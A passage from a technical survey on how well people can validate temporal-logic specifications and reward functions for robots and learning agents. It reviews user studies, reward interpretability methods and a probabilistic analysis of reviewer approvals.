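The fourth misreading is dangerous for validation. Suppose an extracted formula is "if a person is near, the robot is slow at the next step", with no "always" before it. A reader who unconsciously adds the "always" will approve the formula, even though it restricts the robot only at the start of a run.

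Researchers made such mistakes too. One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A typical wrong answer was

$$F\,(R \wedge X\,G\,\neg R)$$

This requires a state in which the light is on and after which it stays off, but it also allows the light to flash any number of times before then. The person who wrote it presumably took "eventually" to mean the *first* time the light comes on. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A correct answer is

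$$F\,R \;\wedge\; G\,(R \to X\,G\,\neg R)$$

Slides about the study, also titled *Little Tricky Logic*, include a version without the "next": $F\,R \wedge G\,(R \to G\,\neg R)$. No trace satisfies this formula because "always" includes the present, so the light would have to be on and off in the same state.

Greenman and colleagues make a slip of this kind themselves when they describe $(G\,R)\ U\ \neg R$, a formula that participants often wrote by mistake, as unsatisfiable. By the definition of "until" in their appendix, any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because there are no earlier states in which $G\,R$ would have to hold.

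People did best at judging single traces, answering about nine in ten correctly. This result is encouraging for methods that ask a teacher to label one run at a time, although the traces were only five states long and the formulas had just a few operators. It does not show that people can judge all the traces a formula allows.

### Judging every plan a specification allows

Siu and colleagues tested this harder judgement with the capture-the-flag game described earlier. Blue agents had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. The 62 adult participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal methods research groups. They learned the game's rules and the notation, and did practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned $5 for taking part and 67 cents for each correct answer,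 with a $25 bonus for the highest score.

Participants had to choose among three answers: the specification is valid, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and loses. A simplified example shows how easy it is to overlook a losing plan. Suppose a blue agent moves along a single row of squares. Its home is squares 0 and 1, it starts on square 0, and the flag is on square 5. The specification is

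$$F_{[0,10]}\,(x = 5)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,20]}\,(x \le 1)$$

This seems to tell the agent to reach the flag within 10 steps and be home within 20. But the agent is already home at step 0, so it satisfies the second half before it moves. It can walk to the flag, stay there and lose. Nesting the operators puts the events in the right order:

$$F_{[0,10]}\,\bigl(x = 5 \;\wedge\; F_{[0,10]}\,(x \le 1)\bigr)$$

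On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the average is about 2.5 points, so they did clearly better than the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three answers. However, half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would score about 50 per cent, and there is no sign that participants did better than that.

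### The bias towards approval

Participants were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations respectively. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias.

They suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. In the flag example, a participant who did this would quickly find the plan of walking to square 5 and back, and approve the specification. Participants who made no other mistakes would correctly approve every valid specification and notice when no plan was possible. But they would also approve every specification that allowed both wins and losses, which are the faulty specifications that validation most needs to catch.

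Siu and colleagues also point to older findings in psychology that people take longer to process negative information and prefer to avoid the effort, and note that Vinter's studies of Z found similar biases. They then reanalysed the single-trace answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected. Participants were usually right, but they had more trouble when the trace violated the formula. In one of the three rounds, correct answers to such questions did not significantly outnumber incorrect ones.

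A misunderstanding of "until" could also explain this last piece of evidence. Of the 82 errors on single traces, 40 came from the belief that "red until blue" is satisfied even if blue never comes on. People with this belief will accept some traces that violate the formula, even if they have no general tendency to say yes. The capture-the-flag results are better evidence of a bias towards approval, because across 60 varied cases, the errors correlated with whether the specification was valid.

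### Format, complexity and expertise

To test whether the symbols made the specifications hard to check, Siu and colleagues showed each specification in one of three formats: the raw formula, an English version with one condition per line and nested parts indented, or a decision tree like those that some STL-learning algorithms produce. Format had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, although participants preferred the English version and several said that it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out. The symbols may still have contributed to the low scores, but replacing them with words did not remove the difficulty.

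The number of symbols and the depth of nesting had no significant effect either. This is weak evidence that complexity is harmless, because all the specifications were fairly simple. People tended to make slightly more errors on the complex ones, and Siu and colleagues think that stronger factors may have hidden a real effect. But the result does not support the common assumption that a short specification is safe to rely on.

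Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.28, so it accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in participants' ranks. Scores also varied widely among the 13 people who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings do not prove that participants had training. Siu and colleagues lowered some ratings after reading participants' explanations, because a few people had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

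After each case, participants also rated how confident they were in their answer. If low confidence reliably signalled errors, a team could ask a second person to check only the low-confidence answers. Among the 49 less familiar participants, confidence was only 0.12 standard deviations higher after correct answers than after incorrect ones. The 13 familiar participants were very confident after both correct and incorrect answers, with no significant difference.

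The group had only 13 people, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, the people a team would be most likely to trust with a specification showed little sign of knowing when they were wrong.

### Making people produce example runs

People who approve a specification after finding one good plan might do better if they had to look for bad ones. Hurley and colleagues tested this idea, drawing on active learning, a teaching method in which students work on problems instead of only reading or listening. A 2014 review of 225 studies had found that active learning improved results in science, engineering and mathematics courses.

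This experiment used a simpler game, in which an agent on a grid won if it reached a goal within 30 steps and never came within one square of a stationary opponent. The specifications limited the agent's position at particular times, using words such as "always" and "eventually" in place of symbols. For each of ten specifications, participants decided whether an agent that satisfied it would always win (valid) or could lose (invalid). Random guessing would give 50 per cent correct. Participants received 15 dollars, plus 2 dollars for each correct answer.

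Hurley and colleagues recruited 55 adults, mostly from the general public, and divided them into three groups:

- The control group only answered the questions.
- The second group had to draw example runs first. Before answering "valid", they had to supply three runs that satisfied the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to supply one that satisfied it and lost.
- The third group had the same task, but software checked each run and rejected any that violated the specification. After three failed attempts in a row, participants could give up and guess, and the guess counted as wrong.

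Hurley and colleagues excluded four people from the second group who thought aloud as they worked, and eight people who had given up on the task, from the main analysis. The table shows the other 51 participants; the scores and times leave out those who gave up.

| Group | Participants | Gave up | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
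| Example runs, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Example runs with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy averaged 65 per cent overall, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every group did significantly better than chance. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve accuracy.

The statistics printed for this comparison contain an error. Both the preprint and the published version give $F(2, 42) = 0.0804$ and $p = 0.453$. ($F$ compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and $p$ is the probability of an $F$ at least this large if the groups did not really differ.) An $F$ of 0.0804 would give a $p$ of about 0.92, while an $F$ of 0.804 would give about 0.454, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

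The second number in brackets does not fit either, because the 43 people who remained after the exclusions would make it 40, not 42. Recalculating from the rounded group results in the table gives an $F$ between about 0.2 and 0.7 and a $p$ between about 0.5 and 0.8. These $p$ values are all well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the finding of no significant difference stands.

### What the example runs reveal

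In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of submitted runs violated the specification, even though a suitable run always existed for the correct answer. Some of these missed a time limit by one step. Others ignored part of the specification or were too short to mean anything. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 runs (21 per cent). Many participants thus had trouble even with single runs when they had to construct them.

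People who constructed good runs did not reliably make good judgements. For valid specifications, however, people who answered correctly were more likely to have submitted runs that satisfied the specification. The task's design partly explains this association, because anyone who wrongly rejected a valid specification was supposed to submit a run that satisfied it and lost, and no such run exists.

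For invalid specifications, the relationship was reversed, and runs that satisfied the specification were more common with wrong answers than with right ones. Someone can find three winning runs that satisfy an invalid specification, miss the losing run and conclude that the specification is valid. Some people who correctly rejected a specification supported their answer with a run that the specification did not allow. Their answers counted as correct even though these runs were not valid counterexamples, so the scores may overstate how often people found the actual fault.

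Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing runs may have focused people's attention on a small part of what the specification allowed. One participant avoided this by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. If the robot could not be caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This is a sound way to look for edge cases, but only six participants said they had considered both danger and failure to arrive.

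Unlike participants in the capture-the-flag study, these participants were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones. The bias towards approval may have been weaker because there were only two possible answers, or because two of the groups had to think about losing runs. It may also have been present but too small to detect with ten questions per person.

Hurley and colleagues also found no significant effect of complexity, education or familiarity with formal methods. Only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5, so the study provides little evidence about experts. The hardest question, which 32 per cent of people answered correctly, contained a negation, but other questions with negations were no harder than average.

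Confidence was again a poor predictor of correctness, as it did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers in any group. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this relationship was stronger for incorrect answers (a correlation of 0.53) than for correct ones (0.32).

Excluding people who gave up also affects the results. Hurley and colleagues decided after the experiment what counted as giving up, and used different criteria for each group. The threshold was an average of less than one minute per question in the control group and less than two minutes in the others. If the eight excluded people had all scored 50 per cent, including them would lower the averages to about 59, 63 and 66 per cent, and the gap between the control group and the group with feedback would grow from 5 points to 7. The lower averages may be more realistic,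 because a workplace check would also include employees who stopped paying attention.

### Why 45 and 65 per cent are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude that people did much better in the second STL study, but the two tests differed in many ways.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
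| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Levels of nesting | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Goal of the game | fetch a flag and return | reach a goal |

A simple correction for guessing is to divide the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. This gives $(45-33)/(100-33)$, or about 18 per cent, for the first study and $(65-50)/(100-50)$, or 30 per cent, for the second, which reduces the gap between the studies from 20 percentage points to 12.

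The corrected numbers still measure different things. The first study gave no credit to someone who saw that a specification was faulty but chose the wrong kind of fault, whereas in the second study that person would have answered "invalid" and been right. The correction also assumes that people who do not know the answer choose at random, but participants in the first study favoured "valid". The second study excluded people who gave up, but its specifications were longer. There is no reliable way to adjust for all these differences.

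The second study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit from drawing runs. With 13 to 15 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 15 points, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 16 points. The group with feedback scored 5 points higher than the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 points lower to 16 points higher. A study would need about 140 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

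The estimate of overall accuracy is more reliable. The average across 43 people was 65 per cent, with a standard error of a little over 2 percentage points, so the true average for similar people on similar tasks is probably between 60 and 70 per cent. Hurley and colleagues judge that accuracy in this range would be unacceptable for most practical uses.

Such a check would add little. Suppose that 90 per cent of extracted specifications are valid, and that a reader judges 65 per cent of both valid and invalid ones correctly. The probability that a specification is valid would then rise from 90 to 94 per cent if the reader approves it, and fall only to 83 per cent if the reader rejects it. The reader would also approve 35 per cent of the invalid specifications, or more if strongly biased towards approval.

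### Objections to the experiments

The experimenters raise most of the objections that a defender of readable specifications could make. One is that the participants were mostly novices, whereas claims about readability are usually about experts. Vinter found that years of experience matter most, so experienced practitioners might do much better. In Greenman and colleagues' study, the participants who were researchers made fewer errors than the students on all three tasks.

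In Siu and colleagues' study, participants familiar with formal methods did only somewhat better than the rest. Siu and colleagues note that formal methods experts rarely practise checking specifications by hand, so their training may not have prepared them for it. Hurley and colleagues think it would be more useful to test people who know the domain the robot works in. Neither study tested such people on a task from their own field.

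Both STL experiments also lasted a single session. In much of the research showing strong benefits from active learning, students had a semester or more. A professional who checked specifications every week, and learned which of them later caused trouble, might improve considerably. They would also know roughly how often specifications are faulty, which the participants could not know, and would have more at stake than the dollar or two that participants did.

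The artificial games may have made the task easier because the rules were simple, the opponents stood still, and everyone knew exactly what counted as winning. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people cannot validate a specification against such a simple intent, they will probably find more complex intents harder. However, background knowledge could make real tasks easier to check. A warehouse manager might immediately ask what happens if a parcel falls off, whereas a player has no similar experience of an invented game. Vinter's results suggest that familiar content can also lead people to reason from what they expect instead of what the specification says.

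A stronger objection is that participants had less help from tools than engineers normally would. Greenman and colleagues note that their participants worked without a solver, a program that can search for traces that satisfy or violate a formula. In the STL studies, only one group had software to check its runs, and that software did not suggest runs to try.

However, tools would be less powerful in practice than the games suggest. Winning has an exact definition, so a program could have searched for losing runs and answered every question without a person. Outside a game, a person would still have to judge the runs the program found. Greenman and colleagues add that a tool does not automatically expose a misunderstanding, because the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way.

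Not all research on interfaces that combine people and tools concerns accuracy. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed groups of robots through a system that combined a language model with temporal logic. The experimenters recorded heart rate and skin response and gave standard questionnaires on workload and usability. Operators showed less stress when the robots completed a sequence of subtasks without help, and more when a sequence failed and they had to consult the language model again. Reducing stress is valuable, but it is not evidence that operators judge specifications correctly. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of explainable AI research in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

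Participants in both STL studies faced the hardest form of the question, as Hurley and colleagues acknowledge. Neither study tested easier tasks that people might do well, such as choosing between two proposed rules. But someone who approves a specification as a safeguard relies on the harder judgement.

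## Checking rewards written as weights, trees or code

The STL experiments tested how well people judge formulas, but most agents train on a reward function, which may be a weighted sum, a decision tree, a program or a neural network. A weighted sum with two terms seems easier to check than an STL formula because it has no nested operators and no "until" to misread.

### A reward with two terms

Suppose the parcel robot gets −1 for every step, and a further penalty of $w$ for every step on which it is within a metre of somebody. If $c$ is 1 on those steps and 0 on all others, the reward is

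$$r = -1 - w\,c$$

The run ends at the dock, and two routes lead there. The short route takes 10 steps through a busy corridor, and the robot passes close to people on two of them. The long route takes 16 steps and avoids everyone. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Weight $w$ | Short route | Long route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −14 | −16 | short |
| 4 | −18 | −16 | long |

Anyone can understand this reward in a few seconds. At $w = 2$, the robot passes close to people twice to save six steps, even though penalizing a close pass twice as much as a step may sound cautious. The best route changes at $w = 3$, which is the six extra steps of the detour divided by the two close passes. Nobody can work out that threshold from the reward alone, because it depends on the building. If the detour took 40 steps in total, the robot would use the corridor at any weight below 15.

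The discount factor can also change which route the robot takes. Suppose $w$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the close passes come on the eighth and ninth steps. The short route then totals −8.33 and the long one −8.15, so the robot takes the long route although neither weight has changed. Researchers do not always publish enough information for a reader to do this calculation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers in detail, and only one fully stated the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step.

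In a formula whose clauses are joined by "and", a fast run cannot make up for a collision. In a sum it can, so the reader has to work out which behaviour earns the most in total. Let $E$ be the set of traces that are possible in the environment, $G_r(\tau)$ the total reward of trace $\tau$, and $A$ the set of acceptable traces, as before. If actions have predictable results, the reward is valid when

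$$\arg\max_{\tau\in E}\, G_r(\tau)\;\subseteq\; A$$

If outcomes are uncertain, the reader also has to weigh probabilities. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a driving task in which a successful trip earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. These rewards rank the outcomes sensibly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still earns 4 on average, more than a car that stays parked. If $p$ is the probability of a crash, the average is $10 - 60p$, so driving earns more than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

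A reader can also reject a good reward, such as the shaped reward in the earlier hallway example, which seemed to send the robot away from the dock.

### Saliency maps of learned rewards

A reward function stored in a neural network can't be read like text, so researchers examine how its output responds to its input. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. They then tested their guesses about the network on images they had made by hand. They trained the networks to predict the true reward directly, which should give more accurate results than learning from people.

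In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid towards a goal block in one of two corners, and earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The reward network received a picture from before each move and another from after it. To apply the correct rule, it would have to find the goal in the first picture and check whether the agent covered it in the second. The saliency map showed that the network was sensitive almost entirely to the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. This rule works in training because the agent hides the goal when it arrives. They confirmed their guess by testing the network on handmade pictures.

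| Picture after the move | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Agent on one of two goals | 1 | close to 0 |
| Agent on a goal, many others visible | 1 | negative |

In a world with two goals, agents that Michaud and colleagues trained on the network's reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Someone who discovered the network's rule would probably have expected it to fail there, but its output was about 0 on a goal and slightly lower everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The rule would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

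Michaud and colleagues also studied two Atari games. In Breakout, the network was most sensitive to the position of the ball, which makes sense because a player scores when the ball hits a block. In Seaquest, it was most sensitive to the score display, and its output became much noisier when they removed the display. They then trained agents on the networks' rewards, with these results on the true reward:

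| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on network's reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Once the score display was gone, the Seaquest reward did better relative to the true reward than the Breakout reward did, although the saliency maps suggested it would do worse. These are single figures for two different games, so they do not establish that the Seaquest reward was better, but they do show that a sensible-looking map does not guarantee a good reward.

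Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by ten changes every output but leaves the best behaviour the same, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely. They warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security.

### Rewriting a reward before displaying it

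Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make use of the fact that many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Before plotting a learned reward, they search for the simplest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping. If $J$ measures how complicated a reward looks, they choose the potential $\Phi$ that minimizes

$$J\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr)$$

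One version of $J$ is the average absolute value of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero nearly everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The method only needs to evaluate the original reward, so it works on any neural network.

Jenner and Gleave tested the rewriting method on a ten-by-ten grid, where they could plot the reward for every possible move. When they disguised a simple reward with shaping, even using random numbers, the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards that algorithms had learned from demonstrations or comparisons remained hard to understand after the rewriting. Jenner and Gleave infer that these rewards contained real errors and were not just disguised versions of the true reward. The rewritten plot may therefore show that something is wrong, but a reader still has to work out whether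 the errors would affect behaviour.

The simplest equivalent reward can also be misleading. Here is the hallway example again, with a third equivalent reward that has the smallest possible average absolute value over the three moves:

| Move | Shaped reward | Original reward | Smallest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| storeroom to hallway | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| wait in the hallway | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| hallway to dock | −9 | 1 | 0 |
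| Average absolute value | 6.33 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The last column looks like a rule against waiting, with no sign that the dock matters. But on Jenner and Gleave's much larger grid, the same measure correctly kept the reward at the goal. Jenner and Gleave accept that no single measure captures interpretability, and suggest showing the user several rewritten versions of the reward.

They also point out that two rewards can have the same best policy but differ in how easy they are to learn from. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the version the reader saw. This matters in practice because the rewards that are easiest to read are often hard to train on. Muslimani and colleagues note that a reward given only at the goal is simple to understand, but current algorithms struggle to learn from such rare signals. When an agent learned poorly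 from GRACE's reward code, Sapora and colleagues had the language model rewrite the code so that the reward rose steadily along the expert's runs. Such changes can help training but give a reader more numbers to interpret.

### Reward trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a state and gives a reward at the end of each branch, called a leaf. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced a method for learning such trees from people's choices between pairs of runs. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined it as follows:

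1. The algorithm gives each run a total score $g$, so that preferred runs tend to score higher. It assumes that a person prefers run $j$ to run $i$ with probability $1/(1+e^{g_i-g_j})$.
2. It divides each run's score equally among the run's steps. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the steps that end up in it.
3. It starts with a single leaf and keeps adding the test that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree predicts wrongly.
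4. It then removes tests one at a time, and keeps the version with the best balance between accuracy and size.

The equal division in step 2 is simple but crude. If a five-step parcel run scores 10, every step gets 2, whether or not it helped. If all the good runs used the left aisle, the tree may reward using the left aisle even if that didn't help.

Something similar happened in Bewley and Lecue's experiment with a simulated car that had to drive to a goal. The comparisons came from a survey of 62 people, who watched pairs of short videos. In outline, the resulting tree applies these tests in order and stops at the first one that is true:

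| Test | Reward |
|---|---|
| Distance to goal below 1.16 | highest |
| Distance to goal below 5.84 | positive, but smaller |
| Vertical position outside −1.64 to 1.68 | negative |
| Bearing to goal outside −2.15 to 2.18 radians | positive |
| None of these | lower |

The first two tests make sense. The third penalizes the car for leaving a narrow horizontal strip, and the fourth rewards it for facing away from the goal. The car always started in the middle of the strip, facing right, so it reached the goal most easily when the goal was straight ahead. Most of the successful runs that people saw therefore stayed in the strip, and the algorithm learned to penalize leaving it. Bewley and Lecue call this error *causal confusion* and attribute the reward for facing away to a subtler form of it.

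This fault is easy to see in the tree, which is an advantage over a neural network. However, Bewley and Lecue already knew something was wrong when they read the tree, because some of the trained cars had made no attempt to reach the goal. Diagnosing a known failure is easier than deciding whether there is a fault at all.

Missing conditions are harder to see. In another experiment, one person compared runs of a simulated spacecraft that was learning to land. The resulting tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed, so the spacecraft came down too fast and crashed. To catch this, a reader of the tree would have had to notice that it had no test for speed. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalized fast descent and the landings became softer.

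Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three simulated tasks for a fast jet: flying in formation, chasing another aircraft and approaching a runway. In each training run, a program that knew the true reward made 1,000 comparisons. The table gives the median performance loss over ten runs, on a scale where 0 means as good as training on the true reward and 1 means no better than random actions.

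| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees had about 20 leaves and did slightly worse than the networks on every task. With either kind of reward, performance didn't drop much until about 20 per cent of the comparisons were wrong. The trees' slightly lower performance might be acceptable in safety-critical work if people can actually check the objective.

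Bewley and colleagues examined one tree for the chase task. It had 17 leaves and correctly gave low rewards below an altitude of 50, and agents trained with it broke this limit in only 8 of 500 runs. But the true reward was highest at a distance of 20 from the target aircraft, and the tree had no distance threshold below 43.3. It also tested quantities that the true reward did not use, such as the speed at which the aircraft closed in. One leaf gave a high reward for being far from the target, based on a single time step from an otherwise good run.

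When they found these faults, the true reward was printed beneath the tree. A pilot reading the tree without the true reward would have to judge from experience whether 43.3 was a sensible threshold. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same experiments and leaves the preferences of real experts to future work. Showing specifications as decision trees did not significantly improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag study.

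### How practitioners design rewards

The researchers who developed these methods interpreted the saliency maps, rewritten rewards and trees themselves. Bewley and Lecue's 62 participants judged videos of behaviour, not the tree. Research on how practitioners design rewards gives a better idea of what other people can do with a reward function.

Practitioners rarely seem to rely on reading alone to check a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes, from the teams' own accounts, how eight research teams designed their rewards. All eight chose a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. A reward tuned this way may suit only one algorithm or one version of the environment.

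Serena Booth and colleagues studied this kind of trial and error in 2023. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that people find it surprisingly hard to tune even four weights in an environment small enough to list every state. The difficulty probably comes from working out what the weights lead to, as in the example of the two routes, since a task this small involves no long code or unfamiliar notation.

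Explanations might help people check a learned reward. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah published an empirical study of reward explanations in 2022. Bewley and colleagues describe it as a comparison of explanation techniques on several human-oriented measures. An explanation could help people understand the rewards ("comprehension" in Sanneman and Shah's situation-awareness framework) without enabling them to reliably predict what the agent will do, such as which route it will take ("projection").

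### Measuring agreement with an expert

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proposed a way to check a reward without having to predict the best behaviour. An expert looks at pairs of runs and says which is better. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* then measures how well the reward's totals agree with these choices:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the expert ranks as equal. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If the reward agrees with the expert on eight of ten pairs and there are no ties, the coefficient is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$.

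For the parcel robot, an expert who prefers the long route to the short one would expose the mistake at once, because with $w = 2$ and no discounting, the reward ranks the short route higher. The expert doesn't need to know anything about weights. Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient either, as long as the runs start in the same way, so the confusing numbers in the hallway example wouldn't change it.

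In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners had to choose reward functions that matched an expert's preferences in Hungry-Thirsty, a small test environment. With access to the coefficient, they chose rewards that trained good agents 41 per cent more often, and their reported mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5. Nine of the 11 preferred having it. With only the reward functions, they must have chosen well at most 71 per cent of the time, since a 41 per cent increase on any higher rate would exceed 100 per cent. The 2026 paper describes the choice as between two complete reward functions, so random guessing would also do fairly well.

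The task in the 2026 study was harder. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. They were given 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's choices, along with descriptions and pseudocode for the eight reward terms. After each change of weights, all of them saw the total reward for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward and measured how often the agents touched down on the landing pad.

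| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Successful landings | 20% | 63% |
| Standard error | 20 points | 18 points |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

The five people in the group without the coefficient averaged 20 per cent, with a standard error of 20 points. This is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Yet those four were trained practitioners who could see the total for every clip. They could have counted the disagreements themselves, so the coefficient only summarized information they already had.

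With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The study's one-sided test gave a $p$ value of 0.042, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A failed landing does not prove that the reward was wrong, because a correct reward can be hard to learn from. Reported workload fell by about 30 per cent ($p = 0.02$).

Both studies tested whether practitioners could match somebody else's stated preferences. Neither tested whether they could find a fault that the expert's choices did not cover. The 2026 study also assumed that the eight terms were enough to express the task. A coefficient of 1 means only that the reward ranks the chosen pairs as the expert did. If the parcel stays on board in every clip, a reward with no term for the parcel can still score 1. The choice of clips therefore matters as much as the expert's answers. For the lunar lander,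 Muslimani and colleagues took clips from agents trained on different reward functions to show varied behaviour.

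## Conditions under which a human check can be relied on

When one reader of a specification is unreliable, approvals from several readers add less assurance than one might expect. Most of the better remedies change the question that the reader has to answer.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a specification is as likely to be valid as invalid before anyone reads it, and each reviewer judges 65 per cent of both kinds correctly, roughly as in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues. By Bayes's theorem, each independent approval multiplies the odds that the specification is valid by

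$$\frac{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{valid})}{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{invalid})}=\frac{0.65}{0.35}\approx 1.86$$

One approval therefore makes the specification 65 per cent likely to be valid, two make it 78 per cent likely and five make it 96 per cent likely. But a team that required all five reviewers to approve would reject 88 per cent of valid specifications. A majority vote of the five would be right 76 per cent of the time.

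The reviewers also have to make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful, because many people misread "until" and other operators in the same way. Suppose that, for one specification in five, all the reviewers share a reading of the formula and give the same verdict, which is still right 65 per cent of the time. A unanimous approval by five reviewers is then right only 75 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for three. Further approvals after the third lower the figure because unanimity becomes more likely to come from a shared reading.

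A bias towards approval, such as Siu and colleagues found, makes each approval weaker evidence that a specification is valid. Reviewers who approve 90 per cent of valid specifications and 60 per cent of invalid ones have an average accuracy of 65 per cent, but each approval multiplies the odds that a specification is valid by only 1.5.

| Reviewers | One approval | Two approvals | Five approvals |
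|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and unbiased | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| Same verdict from everyone on one specification in five | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Independent, but biased towards approval | 60% | 69% | 88% |

When reviewers are biased toward approval, their rejections are stronger evidence than their approvals. The reviewers in the last row reject 10 per cent of valid specifications and 40 per cent of invalid ones, so a single rejection raises the probability of a fault from 50 to 80 per cent. A team with such reviewers should investigate every rejection and not let a majority overrule it. Giving more weight to confident reviewers would hardly help, since Siu and colleagues found almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

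### The machine searches and the person judges single runs

Someone reading a formula has to imagine the runs it allows. A solver can produce those runs, so the person only has to decide whether each one is acceptable.

For the parcel robot, the search could start from conditions that held throughout every demonstration. For each such condition $c$, the solver looks for a run that satisfies the specification $\varphi$ and breaks $c$ at some point:

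$$\varphi\;\wedge\;\neg\, G\, c$$

If $c$ is "the parcel is on board", the solver returns a run in which the parcel falls off at step 1 and the robot docks without it. If $c$ is "the robot is in the left aisle", the solver returns a harmless run through the right aisle. Anyone who knows what the robot is for can see that only the first run is a failure, even without knowing any logic.

The solver needs a model of the world that includes the parcel. The formula mentions only the distances $p$ and $q$, so a search over those two numbers would return two harmless-looking curves. It is therefore better to run the search in a simulator with many more variables than the formula, and to show the result as a video.

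The benefit depends on how good the search is. Suppose it finds an unacceptable run for 80 per cent of invalid specifications, and a reviewer who sees one run per specification judges nine runs in ten correctly. The reviewer then approves 90 per cent of valid specifications and 26 per cent of invalid ones. If a specification is initially as likely to be valid as invalid, one approval raises the probability that it is valid to 78 per cent, as much as two independent approvals from unbiased readers would. If the search succeeds for 95 per cent of invalid specifications, the probability rises to 87 per cent. These inputs are only illustrative. Greenman and colleagues' participants did judge about nine single traces in ten correctly, but they were deciding whether a trace satisfied a formula, not whether they would accept it.

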